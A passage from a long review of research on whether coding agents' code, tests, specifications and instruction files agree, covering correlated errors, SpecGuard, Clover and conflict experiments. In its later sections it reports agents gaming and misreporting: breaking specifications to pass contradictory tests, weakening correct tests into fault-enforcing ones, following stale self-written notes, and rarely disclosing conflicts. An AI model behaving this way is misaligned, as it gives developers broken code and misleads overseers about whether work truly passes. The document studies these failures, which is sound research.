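|---|---|---|
| Flask, a web framework | 84.9% | 100% |
| Seaborn | 83.5% | 100% |
| Pytest, a testing tool | 0% | 96.8% |

Some functions in the rebuilt Pytest may have been correct despite the zero. Zhang and colleagues explain that its parts depend heavily on each other, so a few errors in connecting them can make almost every test fail. The first attempts are a better measure of what the prose conveyed than the repaired versions, because the repairs also used information from failing tests.

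Zhang and colleagues call the result a proof of equivalence, but the tests cover only some of the possible inputs. The score also doesn't measure whether the code does what was intended, since the original code is the standard. If a login module mistakenly had a 60-minute limit and a test expected that limit, the rebuilt module would have to repeat the mistake to get a perfect score.

In the experiment at Meta described earlier, the average score was 5.06 out of 6, but only 54.4% of the graded rebuilds passed all three kinds of check. Paltenghi and Chandra also had agents rebuild each change three times from the same spec. When two rebuilds both failed, their code was nearly as similar as when both succeeded (0.86 against 0.89, where 1 means identical text). Paltenghi and Chandra conclude that a gap in a spec tends to lead separate agents to the same wrong solution.

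Longer specs lost less information. Specs of about 11,800 characters scored 5.55 on average, compared with 4.81 for those of about 2,100. But the long specs repeated 63% of the distinctive names and values in the original code, so part of their advantage came from copying.

*The Communication Bottleneck* (Suau, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Apple on where the losses occur. Models turned arithmetic expressions into word problems without mathematical symbols, and other models tried to recover the expressions. The experiment covered all pairings of 16 models on 2,450 expressions. The best pair, GPT-5 writing and Gemini 3.1 Pro reading, succeeded 92.9% of the time, while the average among the four strongest models was 74.7%. In at least 73.6% of failures, none of the 16 readers could recover the expression, so Suau and colleagues attributed those failures to the writer.

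Specs should convey rules more reliably than these word problems, since they can include formulas and tables. In the same study, two mid-sized models recovered 85 to 88% of expressions from structured formats such as JSON, but only 51 to 70% from the strongest models' prose. This is a good reason to write exact rules in structured notation.

Testing each half of a round trip separately can also overstate a model's ability. In *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) asked models to work through compression algorithms by hand. Models often got compression and decompression right as individual tasks but failed when they had to do both consistently.

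Losses can also build up within a single document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that three leading models of early 2026 corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 interactions. If the loss were steady, each interaction would preserve about 98.6% of the content, compared with 95% in the example above. But the errors were sparse and severe, so someone who checked the document after a few edits could easily have found nothing wrong.

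### Tests that take their answers from the code

A test also needs a correct expected result, which is often hard to determine. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Older test generators, such as EvoSuite for Java, avoid it by running the program and recording its output as the expected result. Their tests pass for the same reason that code meets its own strongest postcondition, and they are mainly useful for detecting later changes in behavior.

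A language model might do better, because it can read names and comments and has seen many similar programs. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested four models of the time on code from 24 Java projects, with and without artificial bugs. The models' expected results mainly followed what the code did rather than what it was supposed to do. The models performed up to 15% better when the tests used names written by developers instead of names generated by EvoSuite. A tester can learn something about the intended behaviour from a good name even when the code is wrong.

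The follow-up was closer to how people use coding agents. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write programs from short task descriptions. For each task, they kept one faulty program that passed at least half of the reference tests, then had the models write tests. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. The models detected 25% of the faults when they saw only the task description, and about 14% when the conversation already contained the faulty program.

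Rereading the description made little difference once a model had seen the code. Tests written from both the code and the description detected 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests written from the code alone, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. This weakens the case for rereading in the 95% example, which assumed that an agent with access to the request would rely on it.

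Models that saw the code often wrote tests that ran the faulty part of the program but expected the wrong result. Asking them to reason step by step or check their own tests didn't solve this, and neither did writing more tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it had to check its tests and 4,374 from the descriptions alone, and the smaller set detected more faults.

Even 25% is low. One reason is that Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately chose faults that were hard to detect. Another may be that a model misread a description when writing the code, then misread it again when writing the tests. Most of the models were also small, so stronger ones may do better in both conditions.

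However, an experiment with older models seems to show that seeing faulty code can help a model work out the correct test results. Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, took tests that had exposed 36 real Java bugs, removed the expected results and had two models fill them in. The models were right about 54% of the time when they saw the whole faulty class, compared with about 40% when they saw only the rest of the test.

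Much of this gain came from a rise in the share of assertions that compiled, from 49% to 76%. The share of compiling assertions that were correct fell from roughly 83% to 70%. The tests also already contained human knowledge, because developers had chosen inputs that triggered the bugs. And a class can contain a statement of intent alongside faulty code. In one example, a comment described a "deep copy", meaning an independent one, but the code left the two copies sharing data. Seeing the code can therefore help when the file also records what somebody intended.

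### What happens to the tests later

A test with a wrong expected result can outlast the conversation that produced it. In October 2026, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, followed such tests through the histories of SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python libraries:

1. They took 145 changes that developers had merged and created 60,780 versions with a small artificial fault, such as an altered comparison.
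2. They kept the faults that the project's own tests missed but that a language model could write a test to catch when it saw both the correct and the faulty code.
3. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code from before the change and the faulty code from after it. The model had up to six turns to write a test that passed and covered the changed lines.
4. They ran each test on the faulty code and on the correct code.

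| Kind of test | Faulty code | Correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

These tools normally keep a test only if it passes on the current code. That rule would discard every fault-revealing test in the table and keep every fault-enforcing one. In one SciPy case, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the model wrote a test that expected that error.

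Charoosaei and colleagues then put each fault into versions of the project up to 49 merged changes later. At the end, between 83% and 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Nearly all the others left the study because developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. The projects' own tests eventually failed on 36% of these faults in SciPy, but on only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. When the researchers combined up to 24 faults in one codebase, the generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of them at the end.

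The researchers reinserted each fault every time, so the persistence figures show that the tests rarely stopped enforcing it, but not how long a real bug would last. The faults were also artificial, and nobody reviewed the tests. A developer who compared the expected results with the purpose of the change would probably have rejected some of the tests.

These tests do the most harm when somebody fixes the bug. If the savings website has a 60-minute session limit by mistake, an agent may write a test that expects a session to still be open after 45 minutes. When a developer corrects the limit to 30 minutes, the test fails, as it would if the developer had broken something. An agent whose job is to make the tests pass could then change the limit back to 60.

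### Tests written without the code

A misunderstanding in the code can't pass directly to the tests if the tester never sees the code. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried this approach on ten real bugs from a Java library. They wrote a plain-language requirement for each bug, and five models turned the requirements into oracles without seeing the source code. The best model's oracles agreed with the researchers' own reference oracles 89% of the time, and the weakest model's did so 66% of the time. For four of the five models, the oracles agreed with the reference slightly more often than with the program itself.

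This shows that a model can write a usable oracle from a requirement, at least for small functions. It doesn't test the whole chain from intent, because Ma and Eisty derived each requirement from the code that fixed the bug, and no customer checked the requirements.

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, varied the information they gave to the model that wrote the tests. That model had no access to the code it was testing, which was a set of small functions. Other models wrote these functions from short tickets that left out some of the rules, such as what to do with invalid input. Of the 48 functions, 30 were faulty.

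| What the tester received | Faulty functions detected, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The ticket | 0 |
| The ticket, with an instruction to plan the tests first | 2 |
| The ticket, with twice as many tests to write | 3 |
| The ticket, with an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| The full spec as a paragraph | 27 |
| The full spec as a checklist, with one test per rule | 30 |

Planning and extra tests added little because the missing rules were not in the ticket. The instruction to test edge cases worked better, probably because it prompted the model to use its general knowledge of what such functions need. That knowledge also produced wrong guesses. On three trickier tasks, the tests prompted by this instruction rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while the tests from the spec never did. For a function that names spreadsheet columns, the tester assumed that column 0 should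 cause an error, although the spec didn't require one.

Haeri and Ghelichi chose tickets with gaps that the spec filled, so they were likely to find some benefit from the spec. But the difference between the two sets of tests was even larger on six tasks whose rules came from published standards, where tests from the spec caught every bug and tests from the edge-case instruction caught 32%. On eight algorithmic tasks, the models made no mistakes for either set of tests to find.

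They also damaged the spec on purpose. When they added wrong rules that described the bugs as correct behavior, detection stayed at 30 out of 30 because the correct rules were still there, but 15 of 87 tests now had wrong expected results. When they removed the rules about invalid input, detection fell to 6 out of 30. A spec that an agent derived from the faulty functions would probably have had the same gaps, because the code contained no checks for invalid input.

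## When separately produced artifacts agree, how much does that prove?

When code passes its tests, the two artifacts agree on the behaviour the tests cover. This is some evidence that the agents understood the request. The evidence is weaker the more often the code and tests would agree even if the agents had misunderstood.

### How far agreement should change a belief

Suppose agents build 100 features for the savings website and understand the request correctly for 80 of them. For those 80, the code and tests agree 95% of the time, and ordinary slips cause the remaining disagreements. For the 20 misread features, if an agent wrote the tests from the code, it probably repeated the misreading, so say the code and tests agree 90% of the time. If somebody independently derived the tests from the request, the code and tests might agree only 20% of the time.

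| | Tests share the code's reading | Tests derived independently |
|---|---|---|
| Understood features where code and tests agree | 76 | 76 |
| Misread features where code and tests agree | 18 | 4 |
| Chance that the agents understood, given agreement | 81% | 95% |
| Chance that the agents understood, given disagreement | 67% | 20% |

The 81% comes from Bayes' theorem:

P(understood | agree) = (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.81

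Tests based on the same interpretation as the code add almost nothing to a team's confidence in it. Each agreement of this kind multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, while agreement with independent tests multiplies them by 4.75. If the team was 80% confident before running the tests, even ten artifacts that share the code's interpretation would raise that only to about 87%, and this calculation is generous because it counts each one as new evidence.

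These numbers are invented, and real tests may be less independent than those in the right-hand column. Konstantinou and colleagues found that the models they tested missed about 86% of faults when they could see the faulty code and 75% when they could not. If a missed fault counts as agreement and the other numbers stay the same, passing tests would raise the belief to about 82% with the code in view and 84% without it. The rise might be larger for everyday faults, since the study used only faults that were hard to detect, but hiding the code is not enough to make a test independent.

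### Why separate programmers fail on the same inputs

Engineers studied this problem with human programmers long before coding agents existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Some supporters also proposed using this method to test software without working out the right answers by hand. Testers would run two versions on a huge number of inputs and accept the answer wherever the versions agreed.

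Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

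Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of those. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles.

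Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and the students had named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had already debugged. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it was useless.

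A year before the experiment appeared in a journal, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown why such failures should be common. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose programs would fail on input x. Later researchers, as in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, call this the difficulty of the input. If one picks two programmers at random and gives both programs the same random input, then

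P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average difficulty, and its square is the chance of a joint failure if failures were independent. The true chance is that square plus the variance of θ, which can't be negative, so the true chance is at least as large. The two are equal only if every input is equally hard.

The same calculation works for people or agents who read a request. Suppose it contains 100 statements, of which ten are awkward.

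| Statements | Number | Chance that one reader gets it wrong | Chance that two readers both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Awkward | 10 | 50% | 25% |
| All | 100 | 5.9% on average | 2.5% on average |

If the two readers' errors were independent, both would get a statement wrong 0.35% of the time (5.9% squared). The true figure is about seven times as high. If one reader has misread a statement, the other has a 43% chance of having misread it too, even though they never spoke. Eckhardt and Lee's formula also counts cases where the two misread a statement in different ways, which a comparison of their work would reveal.

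Debugging can reduce independence further. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. An agent that edits its code and tests until they match may have a similar effect, because it removes the differences that would have revealed a misreading.

### Language models prefer the same wrong answers

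Two language models may answer the same questions incorrectly and also choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies.

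Adding more models to a vote doesn't necessarily solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

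Agreement among repeated answers from the same model is even weaker evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed an experiment in which older OpenAI models answered each question 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a hard science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Many teams have a model from one company check the work of a model from another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may help less than they expect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

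p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while instead reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. Choosing a more accurate checker can therefore help more than choosing an unrelated one.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. They recorded the models' written answers and trained simple classifiers to read verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, this share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the written answers, up to 37% of the claims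 that both models accepted were false.

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model pairs of opposite claims, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, both must be wrong about one of them. But if both accept only the false claim, the check misses the error, because each model is consistent with itself and with the other. It would also miss the error if two agents both wrongly thought the 30 minutes start at login.

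Programs written by coding agents show a similar pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs from five agent systems in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake when testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They used the circle through all three points, although a smaller circle is sometimes enough.

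Majority voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three failed 131 times. But more than half of the single programs' failures came from one very poor program, which the others in its group could usually outvote. Without that program, single programs failed about 173 times on average. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised the average share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting produced less than 30% of the expected gain.

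Both studies used detailed specifications with known right answers, so they mainly measured shared mistakes in implementing a specification. Vague requests leave more room for agents to make the same guesses. In the experiment at Meta described earlier, separate agents tended to fill a gap in a spec with the same wrong solution. A second reading is more valuable if it starts from a different source.

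### Six comparisons between three artifacts

Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, built an early system that accepts a program only if its code, its prose description and its formal specification all agree. Their example is a function that returns the largest number m in a list. Its formal specification requires the list to contain something, m to be at least as large as every number in it, and m to be one of those numbers. Clover makes six checks:

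1. A proof tool checks that the code satisfies the formal specification.
2. GPT-4 writes new code from the formal specification alone, and Clover compares its results with those of the original code on five inputs.
3. GPT-4 writes a new formal specification from the description, and the proof tool checks that it is equivalent to the original.
4. GPT-4 writes a new description from the formal specification and judges whether it means the same as the original.
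5. GPT-4 writes new code from the description, and Clover again compares results.
6. GPT-4 writes a new description from the code and judges whether it means the same as the original.

A proof that code satisfies its specification is not enough to show that the code is correct, because the specification may be too weak. For example, if someone deletes the requirement that the largest number in a list must itself be in the list, the original code still passes, but so would a program that returns a number larger than everything in the list. Sun and colleagues weakened the specifications of 60 small programs in this way. When Clover could try each check up to ten times, rebuilding the code from the weakened specification exposed only 16 of them. Comparing the weakened specification with a new one written from the description exposed all 60.

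Altogether, Clover accepted 52 of the 60 correct programs and none of 240 variants with errors in one or two of the three artifacts. Sun and colleagues left out variants in which all three had changed, because it was unclear how meaningful such programs were. They acknowledged that consistent changes to all three would be harder to detect. An agent produces consistent errors like these when it misreads a request and writes all three artifacts from that misreading. For example, if the description, specification and program all have savers logged out half an hour after login, they could pass every check.

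### One spec from the documentation and one from the code

*LLM2Alloy* (Rashid and Malik, 2026), the study described earlier that found the bug in Flipper, got more independence by starting from two existing texts. Flipper is a library that lets developers turn program features on and off by name. The researchers gave GPT-4o Flipper's documentation in one session and its source code in another, and each time asked for a specification in Alloy, a formal language. GPT-4o then wrote tests from each specification, and the researchers ran them on the real library.

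The documentation requires every feature to have a unique name. A test from the documentation's specification checked this by creating the same name twice and expecting an error, but it failed because Flipper accepted the duplicate. The code's specification assumed that names were unique, and none of its tests created a duplicate. That assumption also misdescribed the code, which doesn't check whether a name already exists.

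Separate sources alone were not enough. When Rashid and Malik had GPT-4o write tests straight from the documentation, it produced 37 tests that exercised 68% of the code's branches, and all of them passed. In three runs, no test tried a duplicate name. Writing the rule down formally seems to have prompted the model to test it. This is a single bug in a study of two libraries, which is good evidence that the method can work but too little to tell how often it does.

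### Proving that a description and its tests conflict

Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, check a task for contradictions before a coding agent starts work on it. Their system receives a description of the task, the existing code and the tests, and proceeds in four steps:

1. A language model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a specification that a computer can run.
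2. The model separately translates the tests into the same formal language, without correcting them.
3. The model writes a connector, which feeds each test's input to the specification and compares the result with the one the test expects.
4. Lean, a system that checks mathematical proofs, verifies any mismatch.

If the proof succeeds, it establishes

¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)

If the formal specification and the formal tests contradict each other, no program can satisfy both. In one task, Django was supposed to write every year with four digits. The specification turned the year 1 into "0001", but the test expected "001".

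The model writes the specification without access to the tests because it might otherwise copy a wrong expected result. If "001" had been in its input, it might have specified that three digits were enough, and the specification and test would have agreed. The model does get the code, which may also be wrong, but with instructions to use it only as context for the description.

Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 tasks whose tests they changed to contradict the description, as in the ImpossibleBench benchmark. The highest detection rate was 72.8%, with Claude Fable 5. The highest rate of proved conflicts was 51.1%, with GPT-5.6 Sol. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol judge each task directly five times and took the majority verdict.

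| Results with GPT-5.6 Sol | SpecGuard | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts detected | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Conflicts missed and declared sound | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Conflicts left undecided | 34.9% | 0% |
| Unaltered tasks wrongly flagged | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard missed far fewer conflicts because it often declined to give a verdict, while the judge always gave one. The judge detected slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard and raised fewer false alarms. A team that also held back undecided tasks would stop about 92% of the conflicts, but would delay about 24% of the unaltered tasks. SpecGuard's main advantage is that anyone can recheck its proofs without trusting the model that wrote them.

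The proofs cover only the formal versions, so somebody still has to compare those with the original texts. In a manual audit of 60 proved conflicts, 52 were faithful to the task, two were weak and six were spurious. In one case from the plotting library Matplotlib, the test expected an error, but the specification had no way to represent one. The connector reported a mismatch whatever the test expected, so the proof established nothing about the test, even though the verdict happened to be right.

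Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 real conflicts that developers had reported on GitHub. SpecGuard found nine and proved eight of those, left twelve undecided, and wrongly reported no conflict in one. These conflicts were probably messier than the artificial ones, but the sample is too small for a reliable comparison.

The formula treats the specification and the tests alike, so a proof shows that one of them must change but not which. SpecGuard assumes that the description is authoritative and that the tests may be wrong. This is reasonable when a person wrote the description carefully. But suppose an agent misread the bank's request and wrote a description that ends every session 30 minutes after login. A support worker who knows the customers adds a test in which a customer keeps clicking for 45 minutes and stays logged in. SpecGuard could correctly prove that the description and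 the test conflict, but a team that followed its assumption would then change the test, even though the test was right.

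## Which artifact do agents obey when two of them conflict?

Several groups of researchers have deliberately given agents conflicting artifacts, without saying which to follow, and counted which ones the agents obeyed. The results look inconsistent at first. Agents often satisfy tests that contradict a description, usually follow an instruction file that contradicts the code, and almost always copy existing code rather than follow their own habits. These findings show which artifact will shape the program if nobody intervenes, which may not be the one people wanted.

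### Tests that contradict the description

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests of two coding benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions, the kind of conflict that SpecGuard tries to prove before work starts. An agent that follows the description fails the altered tests, so the pass rate measures how often agents break the specification. The researchers either changed one expected result or kept the original test and added a copy with a different expected result. Each method produced 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, whose problems are much smaller. For the SWE-bench tasks, they discarded any altered test that passed with the developers' own fix or with no fix at all.

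The prompts told agents to stop and explain if a test was inconsistent with the described behaviour, but many broke the specification to pass the test. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the tasks with contradictory tests and o3 passed 49%, while GPT-4.1 rarely passed. Rates were lower on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the tasks with one changed result. Task difficulty doesn't seem to explain the difference, because within SWE-bench agents broke the specification more often on the easier tasks.

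The prompt's wording made a large difference on LiveCodeBench. When the prompt only asked the models to implement the specification and not change the tests, GPT-5 and o3 each passed over 85% of the tasks with contradictory tests. When it also told them to stop and explain any flawed test, GPT-5's pass rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. On SWE-bench, the stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting agents end a task by flagging it for a person had a larger effect there. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less.

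Zhong and colleagues also varied access to the tests. Hiding the tests brought the pass rate on altered tasks close to zero, but agents solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that drop. It helped most with models such as Opus 4.1 that mainly changed the tests, and less with models that changed their own code to fit the tests.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 348 of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 passed 28% to 30% of the time, and Fable 5 passed 18%. Runs that reached the 300-message limit counted as failures, and the models differed far more among runs that finished.

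The researchers mainly wanted to study the notes that agents keep between sessions. Each agent first spent ten sessions repairing tests that really were out of date, and wrote notes for its own later use. In a typical note, the agent wrote that it should update any test that conflicted with a file it couldn't change.

| Model | Finished runs that passed, without notes | Finished runs that passed, with notes | Change across all runs, in percentage points |
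|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 60% | +4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 30% | 49% | +16 |
| Opus 4.7 | 88% | 95% | +19 |
| Opus 4.8 | 60% | 95% | +45 |
| Fable 5 | 22% | 34% | +1 |

The notes worked much like an instruction file that the agent had written for itself, and the agent applied them where they no longer fitted. Liang and colleagues also built 50 cases in which the code was faulty and the test was right. Opus 4.7 weakened the correct test in 12% of runs without notes and 77% of runs with them. Across the Claude models, most of the weakened tests were fault-enforcing, meaning that they now required the faulty result.

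In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents 20 small tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agents to implement the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that they would accept the task when all tests passed. They did not say whether the specification or the tests took priority.

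| Model | Episodes that broke the specification, out of 120 | Of those, episodes whose report clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | n/a |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | n/a |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

The agents recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of the episodes in which they broke the specification. In one, DeepSeek reasoned that "The tests are the source of truth since I can't modify them." It treated a restriction on editing as evidence of authority, but a file may be read-only because another team owns it rather than because people trust it.

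Ozer and Nti then added an instruction that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test. None of the seven models broke the specification in 280 episodes. Without the instruction, five of the models had broken it in 88% of their matching episodes, and the other two never had. Ozer and Nti also told agents in the same instruction that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of ranking the specification first from the effect of telling agents they could report a conflict. The programs were also very small, and the contradiction was hard to miss.

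### An instruction file that contradicts the code

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specifies one convention and all the existing code uses another. For example, the file specifies `print` for progress messages, but every module uses Python's logging library. Two agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol, had to add a feature to each project, which involved four or five such choices. Each of the 16 kinds of choice appeared in both directions, so a model's general tendency to use one convention could not explain the result. Each agent worked on every project twice with only the file and twice with an extra sentence, for a total of 320 runs.

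Without the sentence, 90.1% of the choices followed the file and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs matched the file. One reply listed the existing modules as going against the instructions. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two of 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests failed.

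The extra sentence told agents to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the documentation, and to report each conflict. It raised the share of choices that followed the code to 91.4%. Both agents now reported conflicts in every run, and neither rewrote existing code.

An earlier experiment had a similar result. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, found that agents followed a written standard over contradictory code in all 39 trials, even though the standard prescribed worse code. They had not planned this comparison. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in this experiment made the better choice 100% of the time with a good standard, 33% of the time with none and never with the bad one.

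Xu and Wu call their sentence a fix, which is right if the file is out of date. But the file may instead state a goal that the code hasn't reached yet, like the library ban in Ghimire and Damian's study. An agent given Xu and Wu's sentence in that study would presumably import the banned library again. The sentence also asks for a report, which is useful in both cases because a person can then decide which text is wrong.

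### Existing code against habits and new instructions

In Xu and Wu's projects, agents followed the instruction file over the code. In *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), agents followed the code almost every time, but the alternative was much weaker. The researchers asked four agents to add an endpoint, an address where other programs can request data, to a small task-management service. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, and Codex CLI with GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Sol. Each task left one choice open, such as whether to return a task's ID as a number or as text, and hidden tests accepted both answers. The study included 5,625 trials in total, some of them in four open-source projects.

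Zhu and colleagues first removed all the existing endpoints to find out what agents do by habit. The four agents had the same habits, such as returning IDs as numbers, and followed them in 359 of 360 trials. The researchers then restored the six endpoints with the opposite choice in all of them, and agents followed the code, again in 359 of 360 trials. However, the task description for these trials asked agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, which conflicted only with the agents' habits.

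Agents also followed some code more than other code. They adopted the less habitual option in 96% of trials when only the three task endpoints used it, but in 4% when only the three project endpoints did. The particular file could matter more than the number of files. In one set of trials with Sonnet, agents adopted the option in 11 of 15 trials when only the endpoint that lists tasks used it, and in none when only the other two task endpoints did.

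Zhu and colleagues tested what could override the code by making all six endpoints contradict the result they wanted and changing the guidance in the task description. They tested two of the choices this way, with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol.

| Guidance | Trials that worked and used the wanted option, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A code example | 38 |
| A written rule that takes precedence over existing code | 59 |
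| Both | 60 |

GPT-6 Sol followed the example in all 30 trials, but Sonnet did so in only eight. Besides its form, the rule had the advantage of stating its own priority, which the example did not. The rule worked equally well when placed in an instruction file, with 60 successes out of 60. In the open-source projects, a rule in the instruction file raised successes from 0 to 117 out of 120.

### Commands and paths that no longer work

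In the conflicts described so far, the code would run whichever artifact the agent followed. Mehtiyev and colleagues studied three real instructions that had become impossible to carry out because someone had moved a file or folder. They introduced small bugs into the three projects containing these instructions and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 fix them in Claude Code. Across 732 runs, they left the instruction stale, corrected it or removed it.

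| Stale instruction | Runs that used the old path | After correction | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| A procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| The location of a piece of code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents used a stale line when their task led them to it. They ran tests at the end of every fix in the project with the stale test command, but no task needed the file whose location had changed. Agents sometimes followed a stale line even when they had better information. In 12 of 20 runs, Sonnet searched the old component folder even though the bug report named the correct module.

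Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, so a count of successes would show no harm. The stale test command led Sonnet to make about two extra tool calls per run, 7.8 against 5.8, and the researchers detected no clear difference in the other cases. The command found no tests, but the system could still report success because the agents had passed the output through another program to shorten it. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of the fix ran no tests.

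Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 130 later reached the right place, usually within a few calls. Only 21 told the user about the outdated instruction in the final report, and none proposed correcting it. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The prompt had asked only for a bug fix, so leaving the file alone was defensible, but the next agent will read the same outdated line. Deleting the line is worse than correcting it, because agents sometimes guessed the old folder from the project's structure, and Sonnet needed as many calls without a test command as with an outdated one.

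### Does authority follow the channel?

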